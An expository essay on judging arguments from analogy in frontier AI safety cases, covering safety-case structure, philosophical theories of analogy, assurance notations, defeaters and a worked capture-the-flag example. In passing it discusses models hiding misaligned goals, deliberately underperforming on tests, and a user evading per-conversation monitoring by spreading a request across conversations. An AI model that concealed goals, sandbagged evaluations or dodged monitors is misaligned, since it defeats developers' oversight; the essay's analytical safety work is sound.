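# Arguments from structural analogy in AI safety cases and how to grade them

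## Safety cases, and the analogies found in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases to inform major decisions, such as whether to build or license a system. Since about 2024, AI developers, governments and researchers have been trying to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence in these arguments comes from tests on the AI system itself. Some comes from an earlier model, another industry or, in the wider debate about AI risk, biological evolution. Anyone who reasons from one of these to the AI system is using an analogy, and a reviewer has to decide how strongly the comparison supports the conclusion.

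### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective, or claim, states how safe the system has to be. The argument gives reasons to think the system meets that standard, the evidence supports those reasons, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of proof.

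Their worked sketch concerns an AI assistant open to anyone with a free online account. The claim is that the assistant has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the assistant could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of "red lines" that experts helped to draw. As evidence, the developer offers test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the assistant's abilities. The scope allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and the developer must write a new case once improvements have used up that allowance. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

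The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules for each product. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. A safety case requires developers to examine the whole system but lets them choose the methods. Critics of safety cases say they can give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that has become a bureaucratic exercise, confirming what its writers had already decided.

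The usual catalogue of safety arguments for AI comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer grants that the system might be dangerous if unrestricted and tries to show that monitoring and other measures would prevent it from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that a system capable of great harm will not cause it because the system reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in order as their systems grow more powerful.

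The sketches also show that the standard of proof is unsettled. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. If that period is a year, their figure is ten thousand times the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, though both concern events that kill thousands of people. An analogy that helps show a system meets the looser target could therefore do almost nothing to show that it meets the stricter one.

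### How things stand in late 2026

Developers now publish long arguments about the safety of particular models, but they are cautious about calling them safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns from rewards for success. It says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

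The guidelines also require someone outside the group that wrote the case to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team must respond, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Each senior leader who then reviews the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. By November, OpenAI was describing safeguards for each stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release.

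Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release and a broader risk report every three to six months. When it piloted the broader format in 2025, it chose the name "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have reached a specific level of risk fixed in advance. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing.

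Outsiders read some of these documents closely. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported a different argument, that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

Google DeepMind includes safety cases in its safety framework. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes safety case sketches and templates, which detail what the argument for one safety method would look like. Its researchers have produced one for the claim that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and another for control measures. When AISI began this work in 2024, it said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available. It also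 warned that experience with less capable models would be "helpful but insufficient" because many details would differ, which bears on arguments by analogy from those models.

### The vocabulary of analogy

That warning concerns an inference from one system to another. In philosophers' standard terms, the source is the better-known system, and the target is the system about which someone wants to draw a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard form of the argument: the source resembles the target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. True premises do not guarantee the conclusion.

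A stock example of an argument from analogy comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. He noted in 1785 that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too might have living inhabitants.

The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied names for the items in such a comparison. The known similarities make up the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. The feature that the arguer wants to infer starts out there. Items move between these groups as knowledge grows, as they have for Mars since Reid wrote:

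| Feature of the Earth | On Mars, as known in 1785 | On Mars, as known today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orbits the sun | Yes: positive | Yes: positive |
| Turns on its axis | Yes: positive | Yes: positive |
| Has a moon | Unknown: neutral | Yes, two: positive |
| Has a dense atmosphere | Unknown: neutral | No: negative |
| Supports life | Unknown: the feature to infer | Still unknown |

In 1877, the American astronomer Asaph Hall discovered Mars's two moons, which added to the list of similarities with the Earth but barely strengthened Reid's conclusion. The discovery that the air pressure on Mars is less than a hundredth of the Earth's seriously weakened the conclusion. Life as we know it depends far more on air than on moons, so the number of similarities is a poor guide to the strength of an analogy.

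The kind of similarity on the list also matters. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Such a comparison is a structural analogy. Surface similarity is likeness in the elements themselves, such as their look or wording. A chatbot that apologises for an error resembles a contrite person on the surface because the words are the same. For a structural analogy, something in the model would also have to connect the error, the apology and a lower chance of repeating the error, as regret sometimes does in people. The transcript alone does not show whether anything does.

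### Explaining, suggesting and supporting

An analogy that is harmless when used for one purpose can be dangerous when used for another. The least demanding use is explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a possible future in which models carry out large technical projects with very little oversight, "analogous to senior technical human employees". Anthropic uses the phrase to show how much independence it has in mind. It does not infer that models have the loyalties or scruples of senior staff, so its argument does not depend on how good the comparison is.

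An analogy can also suggest a hypothesis. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed from this similarity that the drug might also kill pain. Trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people bore that out and gave doctors evidence to rely on.

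Other suggestions turn out less well. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks, and for years they searched the light atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory eventually explained that light differently. An analogy can guide research for a long time before anyone tests it properly, and it can persist by influencing which data people collect.

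The use that matters most to a reviewer is support, where the arguer offers the comparison as a reason to believe the conclusion. Comparisons vary widely in how much support they are meant to give. Reid wanted only to show that life on other planets was worth taking seriously, while engineers have measured the flow of water through pipes to predict the stresses in a twisted structure, because the same equations govern both. Problems arise when a writer changes how a comparison is used without saying so, for example by introducing it to make an idea vivid and many pages later basing a conclusion about risk on it.

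### Near and distant sources

Analogies for AI also differ in how far the source is from the target. The nearest sources are other AI systems, usually earlier models from the same developer or models researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Engineered products such as aircraft and reactors are further away, and natural selection, markets, organisms and political institutions are much further still. Distance is a fair guide to where a reviewer should expect the important differences, but it doesn't measure an analogy's strength, as the water pipes example shows.

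Developers openly draw analogies from the systems most similar to the new one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains what the company calls a "continuity argument". Anthropic believes that its earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide misaligned goals across very large volumes of use. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, it reasons, warning signs would have appeared, and none did. It infers that its development methods tend to produce models without dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and that Mythos Preview probably lacks them too.

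The shared development process is the main part of the positive analogy, and the jump in capability is the negative analogy. Anthropic acknowledges that the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is larger than the gap between previous releases, so it gives the argument less weight than before. It is right to do so, but the jump arguably weakens the argument more than a general discount suggests. The inference from "no warning signs" to "no hidden goals" works only for models that are bad at hiding things, and a more capable model might be better at hiding them. Anthropic therefore has to establish separately that Mythos Preview's covert abilities are limited, and it offers tests on that point.

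The same update draws on deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic's researchers produced some, but they did not find that small changes to the company's normal training readily led to subtle or coherent misalignment. They used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 models, which Anthropic says significantly limits its confidence that the findings carry over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) repeats both arguments and gives each a rough verbal grade. The company concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "unlikely" based on experience with prior models, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on adversarially designed training.

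Comparisons with engineered products mostly support conclusions about how to argue for safety, and are seldom used to predict what a model will do. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on a traditional method for analysing how equipment fails, and recommend a risk matrix of the kind used in civil aviation. The largest inference of this kind is the argument for using safety cases in AI at all. As Feakins and colleagues reconstruct it, safety-critical industries have used safety cases and their techniques can transfer to frontier AI, so frontier AI developers should use them too. They object that much of the AI work uses the name without following the practice. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are one step among many. They argue that many AI safety cases amount to a claim that the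 developer looked for problems before release and did not find them.

Buhl and colleagues note that there is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the industries that have long used them, though practitioners mostly think they do. An analogy cannot justify more confidence in the target than we have in the source. Safety cases may still be a good idea for AI, but their record of use in nuclear power is weak evidence that they will catch the important problems in a language model.

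Distant analogies are rare in published safety cases. Anthropic's August report makes eight main claims about misalignment, none of them stated in terms of evolution, a market or an organism. For the April update, the company lists five kinds of evidence about the model's alignment: an audit, pilot use inside the company, checks on training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities. The closest to an exception is "coup-proofing", an argument in the appendix on incentives in Clymer and colleagues' catalogue, named after the precautions rulers take against their own armies. However, it is a proposed building block, not a developer's case for an actual model. The published documents are too few and too varied to give a meaningful percentage of safety cases that use distant analogies.

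Comparisons with natural selection, markets and invasive species are common in books, essays and talks about AI risk, and some of the best-known arguments depend on them. These comparisons can affect how a reviewer reads a safety case even when they don't appear in it. A reviewer who takes human evolution as a guide to what training produces will start with a higher estimate of the probability of hidden misalignment than one who thinks of a model as an engineered product, so the same test results may persuade only one of them.

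## How to find an analogy in a safety case and write it out as an argument

Few safety cases label their analogies. Reviewers often have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover even the main argument, according to the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). An analogy is even easier to miss, because the only sign of it may be the word "representative" before some test results. A reviewer marks each place where the argument infers something about one system from another, checks which of these inferences matter, and writes those out in full.

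### Marking the steps

For each piece of evidence, the reviewer notes what people tested or observed, including the version of the model, its tools, who used it and the setting. The reviewer then notes the subject of the claim that the evidence supports. If the two differ, the step is a candidate analogy, however the developer has worded it. Examples include a predecessor's year without incidents, a drill that stands in for an emergency and a benchmark that stands in for real work. SCSC gives an example from ordinary software, in which a developer claims that a new version meets a requirement and cites tests of the old one. The comparison can also be unintentional. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, include testing the wrong version among the ways software testing can mislead.

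Taken strictly, this rule would mark every step, because even tests on the finished model happened in the past and the claim is about the future. A workable limit is to mark a step only if the reviewer can name a difference between what was tested and what the claim is about, and can't immediately dismiss that difference. Marking too many steps is better than marking too few, because unnecessary marks are quick to remove.

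### The deletion test

The reviewer then crosses out the comparison, along with anything known only through it, and rereads the argument to see which claims have lost support. If none has, the comparison was an illustration, like Anthropic's phrase about senior technical employees. Anthropic's continuity argument does rely on its comparison, because the claim that Mythos Preview probably has no hidden goals would be weaker without the clean record of earlier Claude models.

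The reviewer has to delete the comparison everywhere it appears. SCSC warns that two lines of evidence that look separate may start from the same flawed model of the system. A reviewer who deletes a shared comparison from only one branch will mistake the other branch for independent support.

The test measures only how much of a safety case depends on a comparison, not whether the comparison is good. If a claim fails without the comparison, the writer was using it as support, even if they called it "only illustrative".

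### Writing the step out

Each comparison that matters gets a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows are the shared features, the differences, the unknowns and the feature that the developer wants to infer. Two sentences go below the table. The first states the source relation, which is the link between the shared features and the inferred feature in the source. The second states the bridge claim, which is that this link also holds in the target.

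An invented example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to write the sentences. A new diagnostic tool has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. The table looks reassuring, with several similarities and one difference. But the source relation is hard to write, because two years of safe use don't show why the old tool was safe. Its architecture and data checks may have kept errors rare, in which case the new interface hardly matters. But if the old tool was safe because its display made errors easy for doctors to spot, the developer has changed the feature that made it safe.

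The sentences should stay separate because they need different evidence. Incident records from the old tool could show why it was safe, but only a trial of the new interface could show whether doctors still catch the errors. A phrase such as "the tools are similar enough" merges the two claims, so readers can mistake good evidence about the old tool for evidence about the new one. If the developer hasn't given a source relation, the reviewer should write "unknown" rather than supply a plausible one.

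### Notations that show the bridge claim

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work on everyday argument influenced the notations that safety engineers use now. He separated the facts offered for a claim from the warrant, the rule that allows the step from the facts to the claim. In an example from SCSC, a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, so the driver is breaking the speed limit. The unstated warrant is that the limit on that road is below 80 mph. In an argument from analogy, the facts are about the source, the claim is about the target, and the bridge claim is part of the warrant.

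| | Facts about the source | Claim about the target | Place for the bridge claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toulmin | Data | Claim | Warrant |
| Claims-Arguments-Evidence | Evidence or sub-claim | Claim | Side-claim attached to the argument |
| Goal Structuring Notation | Solution or sub-goal | Goal | A goal of its own, or a separate confidence argument |

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the simpler of the two engineering notations. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use it in *Safety case template for frontier AI* to set out an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. One type of argument in CAE is substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about a similar object. The assumption that justifies the substitution goes in a side-claim, so a reviewer looking for analogies should start with the side-claims.

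Other types of step can also contain unlabelled analogies. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands part of the same template with invented details. It supports the claim that a developer would take a dangerous model offline within a day by citing a successful test of the emergency protocol. CAE classes this step as "evidence incorporation", but it is an analogy from a drill to an emergency. Its side-claim is that the drill represents real conditions.

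In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), goals are claims, solutions are items of evidence, and strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Writers can attach notes giving context, assumptions or justifications. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that the meaning of these diagrams remains largely informal. Two people can therefore assume different bridge claims for the same arrow.

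Hawkins and colleagues proposed a remedy, which GSN has since adopted. They restrict the safety argument to claims about the system and its hazards, and put the reasons for trusting each step in a separate confidence argument. A small black square on the diagram, called an assurance claim point, marks an inference, piece of evidence or context note that has a confidence argument attached. The confidence argument must give grounds for believing the step, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and show that they are tolerable. A gap is tolerable if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety argument would still hold if such evidence were found.

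In their example, the safety argument for an insulin pump relies on its design document, but a patient might have altered the pump. The confidence argument cites the absence of any reports of patients tampering with their pumps, and the pump's own checks, which would probably reveal tampering. This is a bridge claim from a document to a device, and a reviewer can see exactly where to challenge it. Hawkins and colleagues concede that there may not be time to argue every step of a large safety case this way. The deletion test is a sensible way to choose which analogies get a confidence argument.

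### Defeaters and how to record them

The speeding driver example illustrates all three types of defeater that Barrett and colleagues describe. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a fault in the speed camera. An undercutting defeater, such as the vehicle having been on a private road, is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that the claim is false, such as a second camera's recording of the driver keeping to the limit.

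Undercutting is the main threat to an analogy, because people can agree on everything that happened in the source and still doubt that it carries over. SCSC warns that reviewers easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge how it is used. It also accepts that a critic can always find some way to undercut an argument that falls short of proof. A useful defeater of an analogy therefore has to name a particular difference and the part of the source relation that it would disturb, and an objection like "Language models are not aircraft" does neither.

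*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) limits writers of safety cases to five types of argument step, requires them to search systematically for defeaters, and has the finished case record the ones it has answered. As Barrett and colleagues explain the method, a claim with a defeater against it counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, until someone has dealt with the defeater. If the developer refutes the defeater, the claim is supported again. Otherwise the developer must change the system or the argument, or accept what is left as a "residual doubt" after assessing the risk. In the example of the emergency drill, the defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure.

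Developers are badly placed to find flaws in their own arguments. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people elsewhere in the company look for defeaters first, and then outsiders. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

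### What AI safety cases argue from

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies available by August 2025, including a few older works on safety arguments in general. The studies most commonly claimed that a system is safe within certain limits (a conditional claim) and supported this with test results. The review lists 42 studies that explicitly use empirical evidence, such as tests and red-teaming, and only eight that use comparisons with another system as evidence. It lists 38 with "demonstrative" arguments, in which several layers of safeguards together meet the safety criteria, and nine with comparative arguments.

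These counts probably understate how much AI safety cases depend on analogy. Lee and colleagues call an argument "analogical" only if it cites a similar system, dataset or setting that someone has already validated. In one of their examples of induction, a developer reasons by analogy from earlier models to a new one, inferring that an updated language model is safe because people used its predecessors safely for over a year and it does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. Many of the test results in the larger group also come from settings that stand in for real use.

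The review also found that comparative claims frequently rely on a baseline, such as a previous model, without establishing how safe the baseline is.

### A worked example: puzzles in place of attacks

Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyber template in 2024. The structure of its argument is still worth studying, but their remarks about what models can do are out of date. They thought it very unlikely, for instance, that the models of the time could deliberately underperform on a test.

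The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument about conventional attacks is split into scenarios. In one of them, a technical person with no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system could not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators can't test a model on a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The evidence is that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

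The deletion test is quick. Without the comparison between the challenges and real attacks, the developer has a test score and no support for the claim about infrastructure. The claim about conventional attacks falls too, and takes the top claim with it. The claim about novel kinds of attack survives, because it depends on monitoring after release. The step looks like this as a table:

| | Source: capture-the-flag challenges | Target: an attack on real infrastructure |
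| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared features | The solver must find vulnerable code and exploit it | The attacker must do the same |
| Differences | Evaluators set the task, know that a solution exists and choose the system's tools | Nobody guarantees a solution, defenders may respond, and attackers choose the tools |
| Unknowns | Whether the tasks cover all the skills that matter | How the skills combine over a whole attack |
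| Inferred feature | The system scores no higher than an apprentice (observed) | The system cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level (inferred) |

The source relation is that a system scores poorly on the challenges because it lacks the skills to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

The bridge claim is that helping a non-expert attack real infrastructure takes at least the skills needed to do well on the challenges, so a system without those skills could not give that help.

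Goemans and colleagues come close to stating this. They consider the challenges adequate if they are "strong indicators" of the system's ability to help in a realistic setting, because the tasks resemble the steps of an attack or because scores predict success in an attack. Those are different bridge claims. The first requires the developer to compare the tasks with real attacks, and the second requires data on how people or systems with different scores perform in realistic conditions.

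"Strong indicators" is also ambiguous. It could mean that passing the challenges is good evidence that a system can carry out a real attack, or that failing them is good evidence that it can't. The safety argument depends on the second meaning, which may not hold even if the first does. If the challenges are harder than a real attack, or hard in some irrelevant way, a dangerous system might still get a low score.

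The template itself contains at least three defeaters for this step:

- Evaluators may choose tasks that the system does badly on, perhaps under commercial pressure to release it. The scores would be accurate but would reveal little. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection.
- Separate scores may miss what the system can do when it combines skills. An attacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it, so two modest scores do not show that the combination is harmless. A longer exercise that requires both would test this directly.
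- Attackers may have better supporting software than the evaluators, since people do not always disclose their improvements. The template's answer is to set the threshold low enough to leave a margin, which works only if someone can estimate how much the better software would add.

All three are undercutting defeaters because they are reasons to doubt what the scores show, even if the scores are accurate. A confirmed report that a non-expert had carried out such an attack with the system's help would be a rebutting defeater.

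Feakins and colleagues object that the part of the template about novel attacks gives no argument linking its claim of "no risk" to the evidence, which consists of monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol. Barrett and colleagues filled the gap with an illustrative argument that includes another analogy. They infer that a novel AI-enabled attack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because no past novel attack caused such a loss in the week after its detection. A likely source relation is that past attackers had limited staff and time. AI could remove that limit, so the bridge claim is weakest for the attacks the argument is meant to cover.

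### Where the extraction goes wrong

An analogy is easiest to overlook in a context note. GSN's rules forbid writers to use these notes to support a claim, but in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) found the official definitions loose enough to allow several readings. A note that cites a system's definition might identify the system, point to further reading, or assert that the system matches the definition. Graydon argues that in the structure Hawkins and colleagues proposed, context notes can act as implicit warrants for any step beneath them, because everything below a goal inherits its context.

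If a developer attaches the note "Model B is a fine-tuned version of Model A" to the top goal, readers may accept tests of Model A as evidence about Model B throughout the diagram, even though nobody has argued that fine-tuning left the relevant behaviour unchanged. The deletion test works on notes as well as arguments. If a claim loses support when the note is deleted, the developer should rewrite the note as a claim and supply evidence for it.

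The other common mistake is to combine several analogies into one. In the cyber template, the claim that "the evaluation is representative" could mean that the challenges resemble real attacks, that the people in the baseline experiments resemble real attackers, or that the evaluators' efforts to draw out the system's abilities match what attackers would do. Each analogy has its own differences and needs its own evidence. For example, a careful experiment with well-chosen participants could justify the apprentice baseline without showing whether the puzzles resemble a power grid.

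GSN can make this worse because a single assurance claim point covers all the support for a goal. Two analogies under the same goal then share one confidence argument, and the stronger analogy can hide the other's weakness. The developer can prevent this by giving each analogy its own goal. A reviewer can spot the problem while filling in the table. If the "differences" entry depends on which source the writer had in mind, there are two analogies, and each needs its own table.

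## How to check that the similarities bear on the conclusion

Once a reviewer has listed the similarities and differences, comparing the lengths of the two lists won't show how strong the analogy is. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill came close to recommending this comparison. He held that every resemblance "affords some degree of probability" to the conclusion, unless we know it to be irrelevant. Later philosophers showed why counting fails and proposed better checks, though they disagree about whether any general check can work.

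### Why counting similarities fails

In 1964, the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a deliberately absurd example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. It compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations have the same logical structure. Each swan or segment matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so by analogy congruent line segments should too. The comparison gives no support to that conclusion, because the shared logical structure has nothing to do with why swans flock.

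Counting similarities also requires a way to decide what counts as a property. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, 2021) discusses an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose that belonging to any set of objects, however arbitrary, counts as a property. Then any two objects share as many properties as any other two. For example, a language model, its successor, a teapot and the moon can form sixteen sets, and each pair appears together in four of them. By this count, the model has as much in common with the teapot as with its successor. We could count only the sets whose members are really alike, but then we would be using similarity to define similarity. Nelson Goodman also criticized the concept, calling similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972).

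People avoid the problem in practice by having a purpose in mind. An apple is like a pear if you want to eat it and like a tennis ball if you want to roll it. In a safety case, the conclusion serves as the purpose, and without it the list of similarities can be any length. A developer can enter "same training process" as one similarity, or split it into the data, the filters, the reward signal and many others, without adding any evidence.

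### The textbook guidelines

Logic textbooks offer advice that goes beyond counting. As the encyclopedia summarises it, an argument from analogy is better when:

- the two systems have more similarities
- they have fewer differences
- we know more about both of them
- the conclusion is weaker
- the analogy involves causal relations
- the likeness is structural and not superficial
- the similarities and differences are relevant to the conclusion
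- several analogies support the same conclusion.

These guidelines are sensible, but they conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets "not unplausible" because Reid concluded so little, while Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Each was following a different guideline on the list. The guidelines on knowledge and differences also conflict, since studying the target more closely usually reveals more differences. Archaeologists often have good reason to rely on surface resemblances between artefacts, although the textbooks rank these below structural ones.

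Relevance should settle such conflicts, but the textbooks don't explain how to recognise it. The theories that follow are attempts to do so.

### Causes and essential differences

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for a good scientific analogy. First, the source and target must share observable features, such as echoes in sound and reflection in light, which people noticed long before they had theories of either. Second, the shared features must be causally related, in the source, to the feature being inferred. Third, the analogy fails if someone has shown that the target lacks a property or causal relation essential to the source.

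The causal condition rules out the swans. It also explains why thin air on Mars damaged Reid's argument while the discovery of its moons barely helped. But Hesse's conditions exclude some good analogies, including mathematical ones, which have no causes or observable features in her sense. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve features and the attraction to pointed metal, only that they occurred together.

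Hesse's third condition is the most useful to a reviewer, but it needs a correction. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn, but she judged it for the comparison as a whole. Her example was the old analogy between heat and a flowing fluid, which she thought became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. That discovery refutes the inference that friction cannot create heat. It hardly affects an inference about how quickly heat spreads along an iron bar, because almost none of the heat there turns into anything else.

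The reviewer has to check a difference between two systems separately for each claim. Suppose a new AI model differs from its predecessor only in keeping notes between conversations. This may matter little to a claim that the model will refuse a dangerous request made in a single message, but it matters a great deal to a claim that monitoring conversations one at a time will still catch misuse, because a user could spread the request over several conversations.

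### Connected relations, and why they persuade

According to Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people draw analogies by lining up the relations in two systems and matching objects that play the same role. They prefer systems of relations connected by causes or mathematics to separate relations. If part of such a system is missing from the target, they infer it from the source. This step helps explain why a detailed comparison can seem to have proved something before anyone has checked it.

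Structure-mapping is a useful account of human judgement, but a connected system of relations is not a reliable sign of a good argument. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Antarctica resembles present-day Mars more closely than it resembles the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, so a reviewer who rewarded the closer match would think the analogy supports life on Mars now better than life then. But the extra similarity is the cold, which makes life harder to sustain and so counts against the conclusion. A reviewer has to check whether each matched feature helps produce the inferred feature or tends to prevent it.

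People also tend to recall cases that resemble the new one on the surface. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to make a persuasive case about a new situation that was analogous to the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases with the same underlying relations, perhaps because they have learned the technical terms for those relations.

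A reviewer may think of a precedent first more because of its wording or setting than because it is relevant. A chatbot incident will easily remind people of other chatbot incidents, even if a failure in an automated trading system had the same cause. Asking specialists from several fields for precedents should help. People may think of a comparison easily and agree that it fits, but neither is evidence about the target, because they would make the same inference if the conclusion were false.

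### Stating the link and looking for a bar

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts with how features are connected in the source, rather than with the overall likeness of source and target. His "articulation model" has two requirements. First, the arguer must state clearly how the shared features are connected, in the source, to the feature being inferred for the target. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. Second, there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

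Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, gives a test for whether the similarities bear on the conclusion. The reviewer lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source that are essential to the connection. The argument passes if the target is known to have at least one of them and is not known to lack any. For example, if there are four critical factors and the target is known to have two, the argument passes even if nobody has checked the other two. If someone then shows that the target lacks one of the other two, the argument fails, however many other similarities there are.

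Finding the critical factors is a different job for each type of relation. Bartha sorts relations into predictive, explanatory, functional and correlative ones. The table uses plainer categories that overlap with his:

| Source relation | Example | What is critical | What would block the inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical | The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area | Every assumption in the proof | An assumption that has no counterpart in the target |
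| Causal | Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they live on Mars | The causes that produce the effect, and the absence of anything that prevents it | A missing cause, or a new obstacle |
| Statistical | Lightning shares twelve features with laboratory electricity, so perhaps pointed metal attracts it too | Uncertain, because nobody knows why the features occur together | A difference in a feature that tracks the outcome |
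| Functional | Potters in modern Peru mark their pots to show who owns them, so perhaps similar marks on ancient Moche pots did the same | The purpose, and the circumstances that create a need for it | No such need in the target |

The clearest example is the mathematical one, the proof that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter. Let the sides be x and y, with x + y fixed at c. The area is x(c − x), which calculus shows is largest when x = c/2, so the sides are equal. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a rule for finding the maximum of a function of one variable. For boxes, the counterparts are a formula for volume, a fixed surface area and a similar rule for functions of two variables. No part of the proof obviously lacks a counterpart, so the conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area passes the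 check.

For the pots, the reviewer needs to know why modern potters mark them, which is that several potters share a kiln and have to tell their work apart afterwards. The critical question is therefore whether Moche potters shared kilns, and a closer resemblance between the marks would not answer it. In the statistical case, a longer list of similarities does help somewhat, because it is more likely to include whatever matters, but Franklin was still wise to end his list with a call for an experiment.

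Walliser and colleagues object that terms such as "critical" and "relevant" remain vague in Bartha's account. They have a point, because two competent reviewers could list different critical factors. But the reviewers would then be arguing about how the source works, which is more productive than arguing about whether two systems are alike.

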